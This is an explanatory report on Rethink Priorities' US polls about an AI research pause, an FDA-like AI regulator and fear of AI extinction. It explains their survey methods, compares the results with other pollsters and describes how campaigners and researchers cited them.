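# How Rethink Priorities' AI polls were used and received in policy debates

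## What Rethink Priorities asked and what it found

Rethink Priorities is a US non-profit think tank that does research for charities, donors and policymakers on subjects including farm animals, global health and artificial intelligence. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Since April 2023, its survey team has asked American adults whether some AI research should pause, whether a federal agency should regulate AI, and how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. David Moss and Jamie Elsey have led this work.

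Two events that spring each prompted Rethink Priorities to run a poll. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

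Rethink Priorities posted the results on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, where many readers already took extinction from AI seriously. That September, it also publicised them to journalists in a press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). The organisation calls itself independent and non-partisan and takes no money from candidates or parties. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, warned in a review of AI polling that Rethink Priorities and a couple of other pollsters "may have agendas too". Elsey and Moss did publish their questions, exclusions and statistical model, so readers can check much of the work.

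### How the polls work

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to answer surveys for pay, whereas a traditional pollster draws people at random from the population. Members of such an opt-in sample probably differ from Americans who have never heard of Prolific. Most of the rest of the method is meant to deal with that difference.

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes a survey of Prolific users, who were invited to take "A survey about current attitudes" that lasted about five minutes and paid £0.75. The invitation's title did not mention AI, so people with strong feelings about it had no special reason to click. The survey included two attention checks among the demographic questions, one at the start and one towards the end, and the analysis excluded anyone who failed either. Of the 2,523 people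 who took part in April, 2,444 remained.

Next, a multilevel regression model estimates how answers to each question vary with age, sex, race, household income, education, party and state, including how Republican the state voted in 2020. A sample of 2,444 may well include no Black Republican woman over 65 with a degree who lives in Oregon. The model can still estimate how such a woman would answer by drawing on the answers of people who share some of her traits, and it gives more weight to the broad groups where the narrow ones contain few people.

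The last step, poststratification, weights the model's estimate for each type of person by how many people of that type live in the United States. Elsey and Moss got the counts from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. For party, they added estimates from a large election study at Harvard.

For example, suppose there were only four types of American and the question was whether to pause AI research. All the numbers are invented.

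| Type of person | Share of sample | Share of population | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 or over, degree | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Weighting each group by its share of the sample gives 0.45 × 40 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.10 × 70 = 49%. Weighting by share of the population instead gives 0.20 × 40 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.30 × 70 = 55%. The answers are the same, but the estimate moves from a minority to a majority because older people without degrees, who were scarce on the panel, now count in proportion to their numbers. The real model makes this adjustment for thousands of types of people at once.

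Poststratification can correct only for measured traits. For example, 60-year-olds without degrees who join Prolific may be fonder of technology than those who don't, and census data would not show the difference. Elsey and Moss concede that they cannot rule out such biases. They did test the most obvious one, that an online panel overrepresents heavy internet users. Reweighting the answers by how often respondents use the internet barely changed the estimates, and infrequent users were, if anything, more concerned about AI than the rest. An online poll cannot reach the roughly 7% of American adults who never went online in 2021, but even if all of them favoured a pause, including them would raise a figure of 51% only to about 54%.

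### The April 2023 poll

Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. They had softened the wording of an earlier YouGov question. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and responses did not visibly differ by political party. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every subgroup they examined.

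Support for regulation was broader. Asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of medicines and medical devices, 70% of respondents said yes and 21% said no. Unlike support for the pause, support for regulation differed by party, with Democrats more in favor than Republicans or independents. One possible explanation, Elsey and Moss suggest, is that respondents may have pictured the pause as something companies would impose on themselves, whereas an FDA for AI would clearly involve the government.

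The answers so far suggest a public that wants to slow AI down, but an estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or on society. Fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Elsey and Moss worded the question to measure anxiety alone, and asked about likelihood separately. When a pollster asks how "concerned" someone is about AI ending the human race, the answer could reflect how likely they think it is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel.

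In the poll, 9% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Respondents might understate their real view to avoid sounding unhinged, or overstate it to avoid sounding naive, so the poll also asked them to guess what share of other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The theory was that people are more candid about other people's views than their own. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both somewhat above the 9% who said it for themselves. Elsey and Moss say they cannot tell whether this is because some respondents understated their own view or because people are bad at guessing what others think.

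Respondents showed the least concern about AI when they had to choose between risks. Asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose climate change, asteroids or pandemics. This is a harsh test of concern about AI because it records only each person's first choice. Someone who gives nuclear war a 25% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance is very worried about AI by most standards, but counts only towards nuclear war. In the comments under the Forum post, the Rethink Priorities team acknowledged that AI could be many people's second choice without the question showing it.

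In a later poll, in the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents had no list to choose from. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

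In the American poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Still, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good and 19% an even balance. Elsey and Moss found that worry was more closely associated with this general expectation of harm than with belief in extinction or in superhuman machines. They guess that this is because losing a job is easier to imagine, and therefore to worry about, than human extinction. They also acknowledge that the question about good and harm may reflect every kind of complaint about AI.

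### The June 2023 poll

A few days after the CAIS statement came out, Rethink Priorities asked a new Prolific sample about it, using the same method. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) estimates from 2,407 usable responses that 59% of American adults agree with the statement and 26% disagree. The estimates for support and opposition were similar, at 58% and 22%. Disagreement was highest among 18-to-24-year-olds, though more of them agreed than disagreed. A follow-up study by Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, examined the reasons for disagreement.

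It is easy to agree that something should be a global priority, because the statement doesn't commit anyone in particular to doing anything. Rethink Priorities warns that people who endorse it may not support a particular policy for acting on it. Daily worry had hardly changed since April, with 68% still worrying only a little or not at all.

In the June poll, respondents also gave the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, instead of choosing between phrases such as "slightly likely" and "moderately likely". Three summaries of their answers have circulated since. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15%, and the mean was 26%.

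All three are correct. Take ten invented people who give these answers, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 70, 80

The most common answer is 1, the only one that appears twice. The median is 15, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20. The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26. Three people's answers account for 200 of that total, and the other seven average less than 9. If the person who said 80 had said 100, the mean would rise to 28, but the median and the most common answer would not change.

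The real distribution has much the same shape. Many people give answers near the bottom, including an estimated 13% of adults who would say exactly zero, and a long tail of people give very high numbers. "Americans put the risk of extinction at 26%" therefore describes Americans poorly, since most put it lower. "Most Americans think the risk is around 1%" is worse because it is false; half of them would say 15% or more. Jamie E and David_Moss sensibly recommend showing the whole distribution, though that is hard to do in a headline.

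Another reason for caution about these numbers is that few people have ever had reason to estimate the chance of human extinction, and the authors doubt that respondents fully grasp what their figures imply. A 15% chance of extinction is roughly the chance of losing at Russian roulette. Someone who believed it would presumably worry more than "only a little bit", but that was a very common level of worry in the same poll.

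### The Pulse surveys

From 2024, Rethink Priorities included AI questions in *Pulse*, its recurring survey about charity and the causes that effective altruists favour. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds a great deal of work on AI risk, paid for the first wave, which ran from July to September 2024 and covered 4,890 adults. The second wave ran from February to April 2025 and covered about 5,600. Both waves repeated the question about daily worry, which provides a short time series.

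| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | about 8% | about 14% | about 15% |

Worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2024 and then nearly levelled off. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) estimates how often a randomly chosen adult from the later of two dates would be more worried than one from the earlier date, with ties split evenly. No change would give 50%. The figure was 59% between April 2023 and early 2025, a modest but real shift, and 51% between the two waves of Pulse, which is almost no change. The first wave of Pulse recruited respondents through CloudResearch after a switch from another panel provider, Prolific, so some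 of the rise since 2023 could come from a change in who was answering. The switch does not affect the comparison between 2024 and 2025.

Pulse respondents also rated several statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). In 2025 the average was 1.4 for a statement of concern about biased algorithms and privacy, and 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger. The view that developers should speed AI up to reap its benefits, and not dwell on the risks, averaged −0.3. More than two thirds of adults would rate the statements about risk above the one about acceleration. People who were concerned about bias and privacy also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, although some campaigners treat algorithmic bias and human extinction as rival causes.

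Yet AI again ranked low when respondents in the first wave rated the importance of ten causes, from cancer research to farm animal welfare. AI risk came in the bottom half, and Rethink Priorities found almost the same order in 2025. Ratings were high for all the causes, so respondents still considered AI risk important. Republicans and Democrats gave AI risk similar scores but differed more on climate change.

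Moss told a reader of *Pulse 2024*, the Forum summary by Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), that the team had first hoped to run Pulse every month to catch the effects of particular events, but had cut back when the funding changed. The team planned a third wave for later in 2025, but Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published results from it or from any newer poll of Americans on AI. Opinion has moved since. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% a year later, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade. The 48% who expected more good than harm in 2023 is too old a figure to describe current opinion.

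All of Rethink Priorities' American polls have found broad support for caution alongside low everyday worry. These are compatible, since people can want a regulator for medicines without worrying much about medicines. It is also unclear how low the worry really is, because Elsey and Moss had no figures for how much the same people worry about anything else. Someone arguing for stricter rules can cite the 51% support for a pause, 70% for a regulator and 59% for the CAIS statement, while someone arguing that voters care more about other issues can cite the 72% who worried little or not at all and the 4% who put AI first among threats to humanity. In the April report, Elsey and Moss themselves expected the public to be "broadly receptive" to well-designed regulation, but saw "little mass appeal" in positions much more extreme than that.

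## How the results compare with other polls

Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 poll partly as a check on earlier ones. It modelled its pause question on one by YouGov, a commercial pollster with its own online panel of volunteers. It based its questions about a regulator and about whether AI will do more good than harm on ones by Monmouth University, which telephones people drawn at random. In 2023, all the pollsters compared here found that more people supported than opposed the pause, the regulator and the CAIS statement, though the margins varied widely. Rethink Priorities' respondents were much more optimistic than the other pollsters' about whether AI will do more good than harm.

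### A pause on AI research

YouGov (2023) asked about a pause first, on 3 April, shortly after the open letter came out. It told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69%, with 13% opposed and 18% unsure.

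Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities thought well of YouGov but objected to this question. It mentioned a thousand prominent supporters of a pause but no opponents, which Wildeford expected to push respondents towards support. A better question would have presented both sides.

YouGov had the same worry and ran an experiment. Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. The first repeated the original. The second added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits. The third left out the letter and every argument, and simply asked about a six-month pause. Support came to 61%, 60% and 57% respectively. (Rethink Priorities gives the last figure as 58%.)

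A few days later, Elsey and Moss asked their version of the question. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and added an opposing view from "other technology leaders". They also offered a neutral answer. Support fell to 51%.

YouGov repeated its plain question in June for *Views on AI* (2023). In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new advocacy organisation that favours caution on AI, hired YouGov to ask voters about a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". All seven results come from online volunteers. The net margin is support minus opposition, in percentage points.

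| Date in 2023 | Pollster | Sample | What the question included | Support | Oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov | 20,810 adults | More than 1,000 leaders in favour | 69% | 13% | +56 |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | a third of 1,000 citizens | The same | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | a third of 1,000 citizens | The same, plus critics | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| 7–11 April | YouGov | a third of 1,000 citizens | No arguments | 57% | 22% | +35 |
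| 14 April | Elsey and Moss | 2,444 adults | "Some" leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | +26 |
| 1–5 June | YouGov | 2,000 citizens | No arguments | 56% | 20% | +36 |
| 18–21 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters | "Legally enforced" | 49% | 25% | +24 |

The net margin fell by 30 points between YouGov's first poll and Rethink Priorities' poll. Fairer wording can't account for the whole drop, because 14 points of it came between YouGov's first and second polls, which used the same wording. The margin fell another 2 points when YouGov added the critics' side to its question. The remaining 14 points are the difference between that two-sided question and Rethink Priorities' question, which was also two-sided.

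Chance could account for some of the first drop. Support fell by 8 points, and each figure in the second poll has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points because only about 330 people saw each version. The letter was also no longer fresh news. The order of the questions had changed too. People in the second poll answered questions about AI and eight other things that might end humanity before they were asked about the pause. Support fell even though those questions might have been expected to raise it.

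Elsey and Moss suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain the second drop. YouGov's experiment gives this only weak support, since adding a counter-argument barely changed the answers, but its groups were so small that it could easily have missed a wording effect of 7 points. The neutral option also explains little of the drop, since 24% of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose "neutral" or "don't know", while 20% took no side on YouGov's two-sided question. The remaining possible explanations are that the polls used different panels and that one attributed the opposing view to unnamed critics and the other to fellow technology leaders. Nobody has tested these separately.

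AIPI wants AI slowed down, yet the poll it paid for found the lowest support in the table, so sponsors' hopes can't explain the differences. The phrase "legally enforced" in AIPI's question makes plain that the government would compel companies to stop, and the question, as AI Impacts records it, sets no six-month limit.

Stronger measures had even less support. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concludes that most people support a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. In a March 2023 poll of 2,052 people by the consultancy Public First, 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. In answer to a question about the pace of development, 33% favored slowing down, 11% speeding up and 39% continuing at about the same pace. When AIPI asked voters to choose between slower and faster, 72% chose slower. Many people who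 choose "slower" over "faster" would apparently accept the current pace.

### A federal regulator

Monmouth University (2023) used live interviewers, calling landlines and mobile phones, to ask 805 adults in late January whether they would favour a federal agency for AI modelled on the FDA. It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question online in April and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. AIPI asked in July without mentioning the FDA and found 56% in favour and 14% opposed.

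Monmouth and AIPI found similar levels of support, while Rethink Priorities found a different level. But 30% of AIPI's voters said they were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, compared with 9% for Rethink Priorities and 4% for Monmouth, whose interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it. The table therefore compares only people who took a side, which is fairer. It covers these three polls and three others, by Public First, the progressive pollster Data for Progress and the market research company Ipsos. Those three come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the group updated until January 2024.

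| Pollster, 2023 | Sample and mode | What respondents judged | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 805 adults, phone | Agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | 2,052 people, online | New agency like the FDA | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | 1,194 likely voters, online | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 70% |
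| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | Agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| Ipsos, April | 1,120 people, online | Oversight body for AI | 69% | 18% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters, online | Federal agency | 56% | 14% | 80% |

On this measure, Rethink Priorities' result nearly matches AIPI's, but Monmouth's differs from both by more than its 5.7-point margin of error can explain. If Monmouth's interviewers pressed undecided people to answer, that would explain the gap only if nearly all of those people opposed an agency. AIPI found 56% in support and 14% opposed, while Monmouth found 55% and 41%, so 27 of the 30 unsure voters in every hundred in AIPI's poll would have to choose "oppose".

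Timing is a more plausible explanation, because Monmouth polled before GPT-4 and the open letter, and the later polls in the table show higher support almost in order of date. But in November 2022, an online Harris poll for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had already found 82% in favour of regulating AI. That question, as AI Impacts summarises it, did not specify an agency. The remaining possible explanation is the sample, since people who answer a stranger's phone call may be warier of new federal agencies than people who fill in surveys online. Monmouth found only 36% of Republicans in favour, against 70% of Democrats. Because Monmouth differed from the others in date, method and sample, the polls can't show which mattered.

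### More good than harm?

Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good, while Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%. Rethink Priorities called this difference its largest departure from earlier polls and offered several possible reasons, most of which can be checked.

The polls' different answer options can explain a good part of the gap between their results, but not all of it. Monmouth offered three answers: more good, more harm, or "about equal amounts", which 46% chose. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so, and only 19% chose an even balance. If 27 points of Monmouth's middle group were mild optimists and were counted as "more good" instead, the middle group would match Rethink Priorities' 19%. Optimists would then rise to 36%, still 12 points below Rethink Priorities'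 result, and pessimists would remain at 41%, compared with Rethink Priorities' 31%.

Elsey and Moss also mention that Monmouth polled earlier and questioned fewer people, but neither explains much of the difference. Monmouth had asked the same question in 2015 and got 11% and 42%, so the answers had hardly changed in eight years, and the spring of 2023 brought a good deal of alarming news about AI. A sample of 805 is also too large for sampling error to explain a 39-point gap.

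Their last suggestion is that the phrase "computers that can think for themselves" might call to mind something hostile. Monmouth's questionnaire uses a version of the phrase to define AI in the question just before the good-or-harm question, which begins, "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Someone who hears both questions is judging an invention that doesn't exist yet more than the software on their phone, and may be thinking of films about it.

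Other polls from that spring asked for a general verdict on AI. They give a rough test of that explanation.

| Pollster, 2023 | Sample and mode | Verdict on AI | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 805 adults, phone | More good or more harm | 9% | 41% | −32 |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | More good or more harm | 48% | 31% | +17 |
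| Fox News, April | 1,004 registered voters, phone | Good or bad for society | 38% | 46% | −8 |
| Ipsos, April | 1,008 people, online | Favourable or unfavourable | 39% | 43% | −4 |
| YouGov, June | 2,000 citizens, online | Effect on society | 29% | 35% | −6 |

Monmouth is an outlier on optimism, which fits the idea that its wording put people off. Rethink Priorities is also an outlier, as the only one of the five pollsters to find more optimists than pessimists. The other pollsters' questions all differed from its own, and people might be more hopeful when asked what AI will do than when asked what it is doing now. Still, people on Prolific seem to have liked AI more than other Americans did, even after poststratification.

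If so, this may have affected the pause result as well. Elsey and Moss found that people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. A sample with too many optimists would therefore understate support for one, and Rethink Priorities' 51% was lower than any of YouGov's own figures. The high support it found for a regulator is harder to explain this way, since optimists were also less keen on regulation.

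### The CAIS statement and fear of extinction

Pollsters asking about the CAIS statement quoted the same sentence, so the wording at least stayed constant. In early June 2023, YouGov found that 55% of adult citizens agreed and 18% disagreed, a net margin of +37. In the same week, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed, a net margin of +33. The two results are closer than the 8-point difference in disagreement suggests, because 27% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while 12% of Rethink Priorities' respondents were in the neutral category.

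AIPI's July poll got 70% to 11%, or +59, according to its announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov ran this poll too, using the same sentence as in June. But it was taken seven weeks later and surveyed voters instead of all adult citizens. AIPI's questionnaire also dealt at length with catastrophe, hacking and untrustworthy executives. If asked first, such questions can prime people to agree that a risk deserves priority.

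Those same 1,001 voters backed the CAIS statement by 59 points but a legally enforced pause by only 24. As Rethink Priorities had warned, agreement with the statement didn't fully translate into support for a particular policy.

In YouGov's first poll, which asked directly about extinction, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov then removed the preceding questions that might have alarmed people, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let respondents say that AI couldn't cause extinction. The figure was again 46%. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). In January, Monmouth had found that 55% were worried about AI threatening humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015.

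The polls found similar overall levels of concern but opposite age patterns. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Monmouth's, 46% of those under 35 were worried, compared with 61% of those 55 and over. One possible reason is that older people who join an online panel are more comfortable with computers than older people who answer a landline. A single poll is not enough to support a claim about which age group fears AI most.

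### Pew's measure of concern

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has a stronger method than any of the online polls so far. It invites people at randomly chosen home addresses to join a standing panel that answers surveys online, and provides internet access to those who need it. People can join only if they are invited, though some of those invited refuse.

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, it found 37% more concerned, 18% more excited and 45% equally both. By August 2023, 52% were more concerned and 10% more excited. In June 2025, the figures were 50% and 10%. Because the question and the type of sample have stayed the same, this is good evidence that concern rose and excitement fell between 2021 and 2023, and that both then held steady.

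Pew's result is only weak evidence about support for a pause, though, and the closeness of its 52% to Rethink Priorities' 51% is a coincidence. Pew measures the balance of people's feelings about AI in everyday life, and someone may dislike chatbots at the bank without wanting laboratories to stop work. The "equally" group could fall on either side of a policy question. Even AIPI's version of the excited-or-concerned question produced a different result. In July 2023, 62% of its voters were concerned and 21% excited. AIPI labelled its middle option "neutral", and only 16% chose it, so mixed feelings about AI are evidently much more common than having no feelings either way.

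### Where opinion stands in 2026

The public mood on AI remains negative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 56% of 1,007 likely voters were more concerned than excited in June, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Both figures are a little lower than in 2023, but the institute had changed its supplier of online respondents. YouGov also found little change. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 54% of adult citizens described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. Both figures were the same a year later in its *AI* (2026), though the share who called themselves sceptical fell from 44% to 38%.

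More voters were concerned than excited about AI in every party and age group that the AI Policy Institute reported on in June. Democrats were more concerned than excited by 61% to 14%, and Republicans by 52% to 23%. Voters aged 18 to 34 were the least concerned, at 41% to 26%, while 73% of those 65 and over were concerned. Rethink Priorities found more optimists than pessimists in 2023, but it asked a different question.

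Public opinion on policy is harder to interpret because the results depend so much on the options pollsters offer. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, reported that 64% of 2,000 adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). AIPI's June 2026 poll asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

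## Who cited the polls, and for what

Nearly all the documented citations of Rethink Priorities' polls come from people who already worked on AI risk or studied public opinion about it. Campaigners cited the findings of support for a pause and for the CAIS statement, and academics cited the finding of support for a regulator. Few of them mentioned how little respondents worried about AI. As far as the record shows, journalists and lawmakers used other organisations' polls.

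### Campaigners for a pause

In September 2023 the EA Forum held a week-long debate on pausing AI. Holly Elmore, who had moved from animal advocacy to campaigning for an indefinite global pause, argued there for taking that demand to the public. Elmore wrote that people worried about AI had mostly worked from inside companies and government offices and had neglected polls, letters and protests, which could make a pause seem safer for politicians to support.

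That plan depended on public support, and Elmore called Americans "shockingly supportive" of a pause. The evidence was a YouGov poll that found 58–61% in favour across different wordings, and another from August that found 58%. There was also a note in brackets that Rethink Priorities had "replicated the poll and got 51%".

The 51% is correct, and Elmore was fair-minded to quote a figure lower than YouGov's. Elmore also left out the 69% from YouGov's first poll, which would have helped the argument most. But the word "replicated" is misleading, because Rethink Priorities had set out to "conceptually replicate and extend" YouGov's poll, which means testing the same idea with a different question. Anyone who read only Elmore's version would attribute the gap of seven to ten points to chance or a different sample, when the wording had also changed.

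Elmore left out the 25% who opposed a pause and the 72% who worried about AI only a little or not at all. The second omission matters more because the essay was about getting voters to pressure politicians, and people seldom do that over an issue that hardly worries them.

Several replies discussed what "public support" means. One commenter thought that if the public already wanted to go slowly on AI, campaigners should focus on policymakers or on reducing the industry's opposition. Another answered that the public did not yet support this in the way that matters, since almost half of Americans tell pollsters they would ban factory farming, yet no ban is in sight. This second commenter wanted to know how many voters would rank AI among the issues that decide their vote.

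A third commenter, evidently from Rethink Priorities' survey team, accepted the general point but thought the comparison unfair. The commenter argued that a farming ban would deprive most respondents of food they enjoy, while a pause on AI would require less personal sacrifice. It is also less obvious which answer about a pause sounds virtuous. The team had looked for signs that people changed their answers about AI to make a good impression and found none. When it reran the farming poll, support dropped to about 15%. Support for a pause held up far better when the team reworded that question, which suggests it is more robust than support for a farming ban.

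Other readers objected to relying on such polls. One pointed out that Americans are among the gloomiest people in the world about AI in Ipsos surveys, so their views are a poor guide to support for a *global* pause. Elmore replied that the essay was about American advocacy. Another reader cited a survey of 20 countries in which majorities in Russia, Italy, India and South Korea called genetically modified food unsafe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. By this argument, the 51% figure can still measure what people want, but a campaigner can't also use it as evidence that AI is dangerous.

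PauseAI, a campaign group with the same aim as Elmore, keeps a fuller record in *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. For the CAIS statement, it lists the respondents who disagreed or were neutral as well as the 59% who agreed. For the pause, it gives 50% in favour and 25% against. The correct figure for support is 51%, and the error removes a majority that would help PauseAI's case, so it looks like carelessness rather than spin. PauseAI omits the low level of worry and the 4% who thought AI the most likely cause of extinction, but it also omits the 70% who wanted a regulator, which was Rethink Priorities' most useful number for a campaigner.

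### Reference works and the charge of bias

AI Impacts made the most complete use of the polls, and its selection was balanced. Its catalogue includes the results on a pause, a regulator and the chances of extinction, the 4% figure, and the full distribution of answers about daily worry from both April and June 2023.

 

The one error is a figure of 49% for the people who expected more good than harm, where Rethink Priorities reported 48%. In its September 2023 summary, AI Impacts also compared the June poll's median estimate of a 15% chance of extinction with a median of 1% from Public First, and concluded that the answers depend heavily on how a pollster asks the question.

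Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, repeats the 59%, 26% and 4% figures. It also reports that 18% of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought AI was not a threat yet, but Rethink Priorities' press release gives that figure as 7.9%.

AI Impacts warned beside both polls that Rethink Priorities "may have an agenda" and might decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. It attached the same warning to Data for Progress. Elsey and Moss declare independence from parties and candidates, but an organisation with roots in effective altruism might still prefer to find that the public fears AI.

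Rethink Priorities' own publications are a better answer. It reported lower support for an AI pause than any of YouGov's polls did. The headline of its press release was about support for regulation, but further down Rethink Priorities told journalists that worry about AI was low, that AI came last among the named threats to humanity, and that respondents were optimistic about its effects.

Rethink Priorities also ran a follow-up study of the people who had rejected the CAIS statement. It found that 36% thought other problems mattered more, often climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% to 28%). Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction. A campaigner might want such a study privately, to learn which objections to answer, but would have less reason to publicise it.

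The published polls may not include everything Rethink Priorities asked about AI. The June survey reportedly had three more AI questions that Rethink Priorities reserved for private analysis. The third wave of Pulse has not appeared either, though a shortage of money could explain that.

Suppose a pollster put one question to five samples of 2,444 people and published only the highest result. Chance would typically move each result about 1 percentage point from the true figure, and the highest of the five would on average be about 1.2 points too high. Hiding repeat polls therefore could not have turned 45% support for a pause into 51%. Choosing which questions to publish could have a much larger effect, because support for slowing AI in 2023 ranged from 33% to 72% depending on the answer options. There is no evidence that Rethink Priorities published questions selectively, but an outsider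 would need a list of every question it asked to rule that out.

### Researchers and policy analysts

The most substantial academic use is in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper reviews surveys from North America and Europe for an audience that included policymakers, developers and campaigners. It cites the 70% who wanted an agency like the FDA, and specifies that they "leaned yes or supported" it.

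They compare this with Monmouth's finding on nearly the same question. They give both sides for Monmouth, 55% to 41%, but leave out the 21% who said no in the Rethink Priorities poll. Readers see a 15-point difference in support, but the net margins, +14 and +49, differ by 35 points.

Dreksler and colleagues also single out the question about daily worry as a useful way to measure anxiety about AI. They don't report the answers, although they later complain that too few studies examine whether concern about AI affects people day to day. They call the evidence comparing AI with other global risks limited and out of date, and rely on Public First and a 2018 survey. They don't cite the 4% result from April 2023, which would have been relevant there, or mention the 51% support for a pause in their chapters on general attitudes, risks and regulation.

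They warn that some of AIPI's questions gave an argument for and an argument against a policy before asking for a view, so the result may depend on which argument respondents found more appealing. Rethink Priorities built its pause question in much the same way, so the same caution applies to it.

In April 2025 members of the team wrote a shorter commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites no Rethink Priorities poll. It reports that 82% of US voters in July 2023 thought tech executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and that 41% preferred international regulation of AI while 24% preferred national regulation. Both results match AIPI's. The text doesn't name AIPI, so an official who didn't follow the links would not learn that the numbers came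 from a group that campaigns for caution.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They rely on their own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries and don't mention Rethink Priorities by name in making that case, although its polls would seem relevant to work on how to talk to the public about AI.

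### The press and Congress

Rethink Priorities sought press coverage with a release on 28 September 2023, more than five months after the April poll and nearly four months after the June poll. The release summarised three studies and offered a contact for interviews, but did not call for any action. Web searches turn up no news story that used it. News archives, congressional testimony and responses to government consultations may contain citations that these searches miss, but none has been found.

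In its 2023 tax filing, reproduced in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, the organisation mentioned prominent coverage in *The Times* of a report on smuggling AI chips into China, which was separate from its polling.

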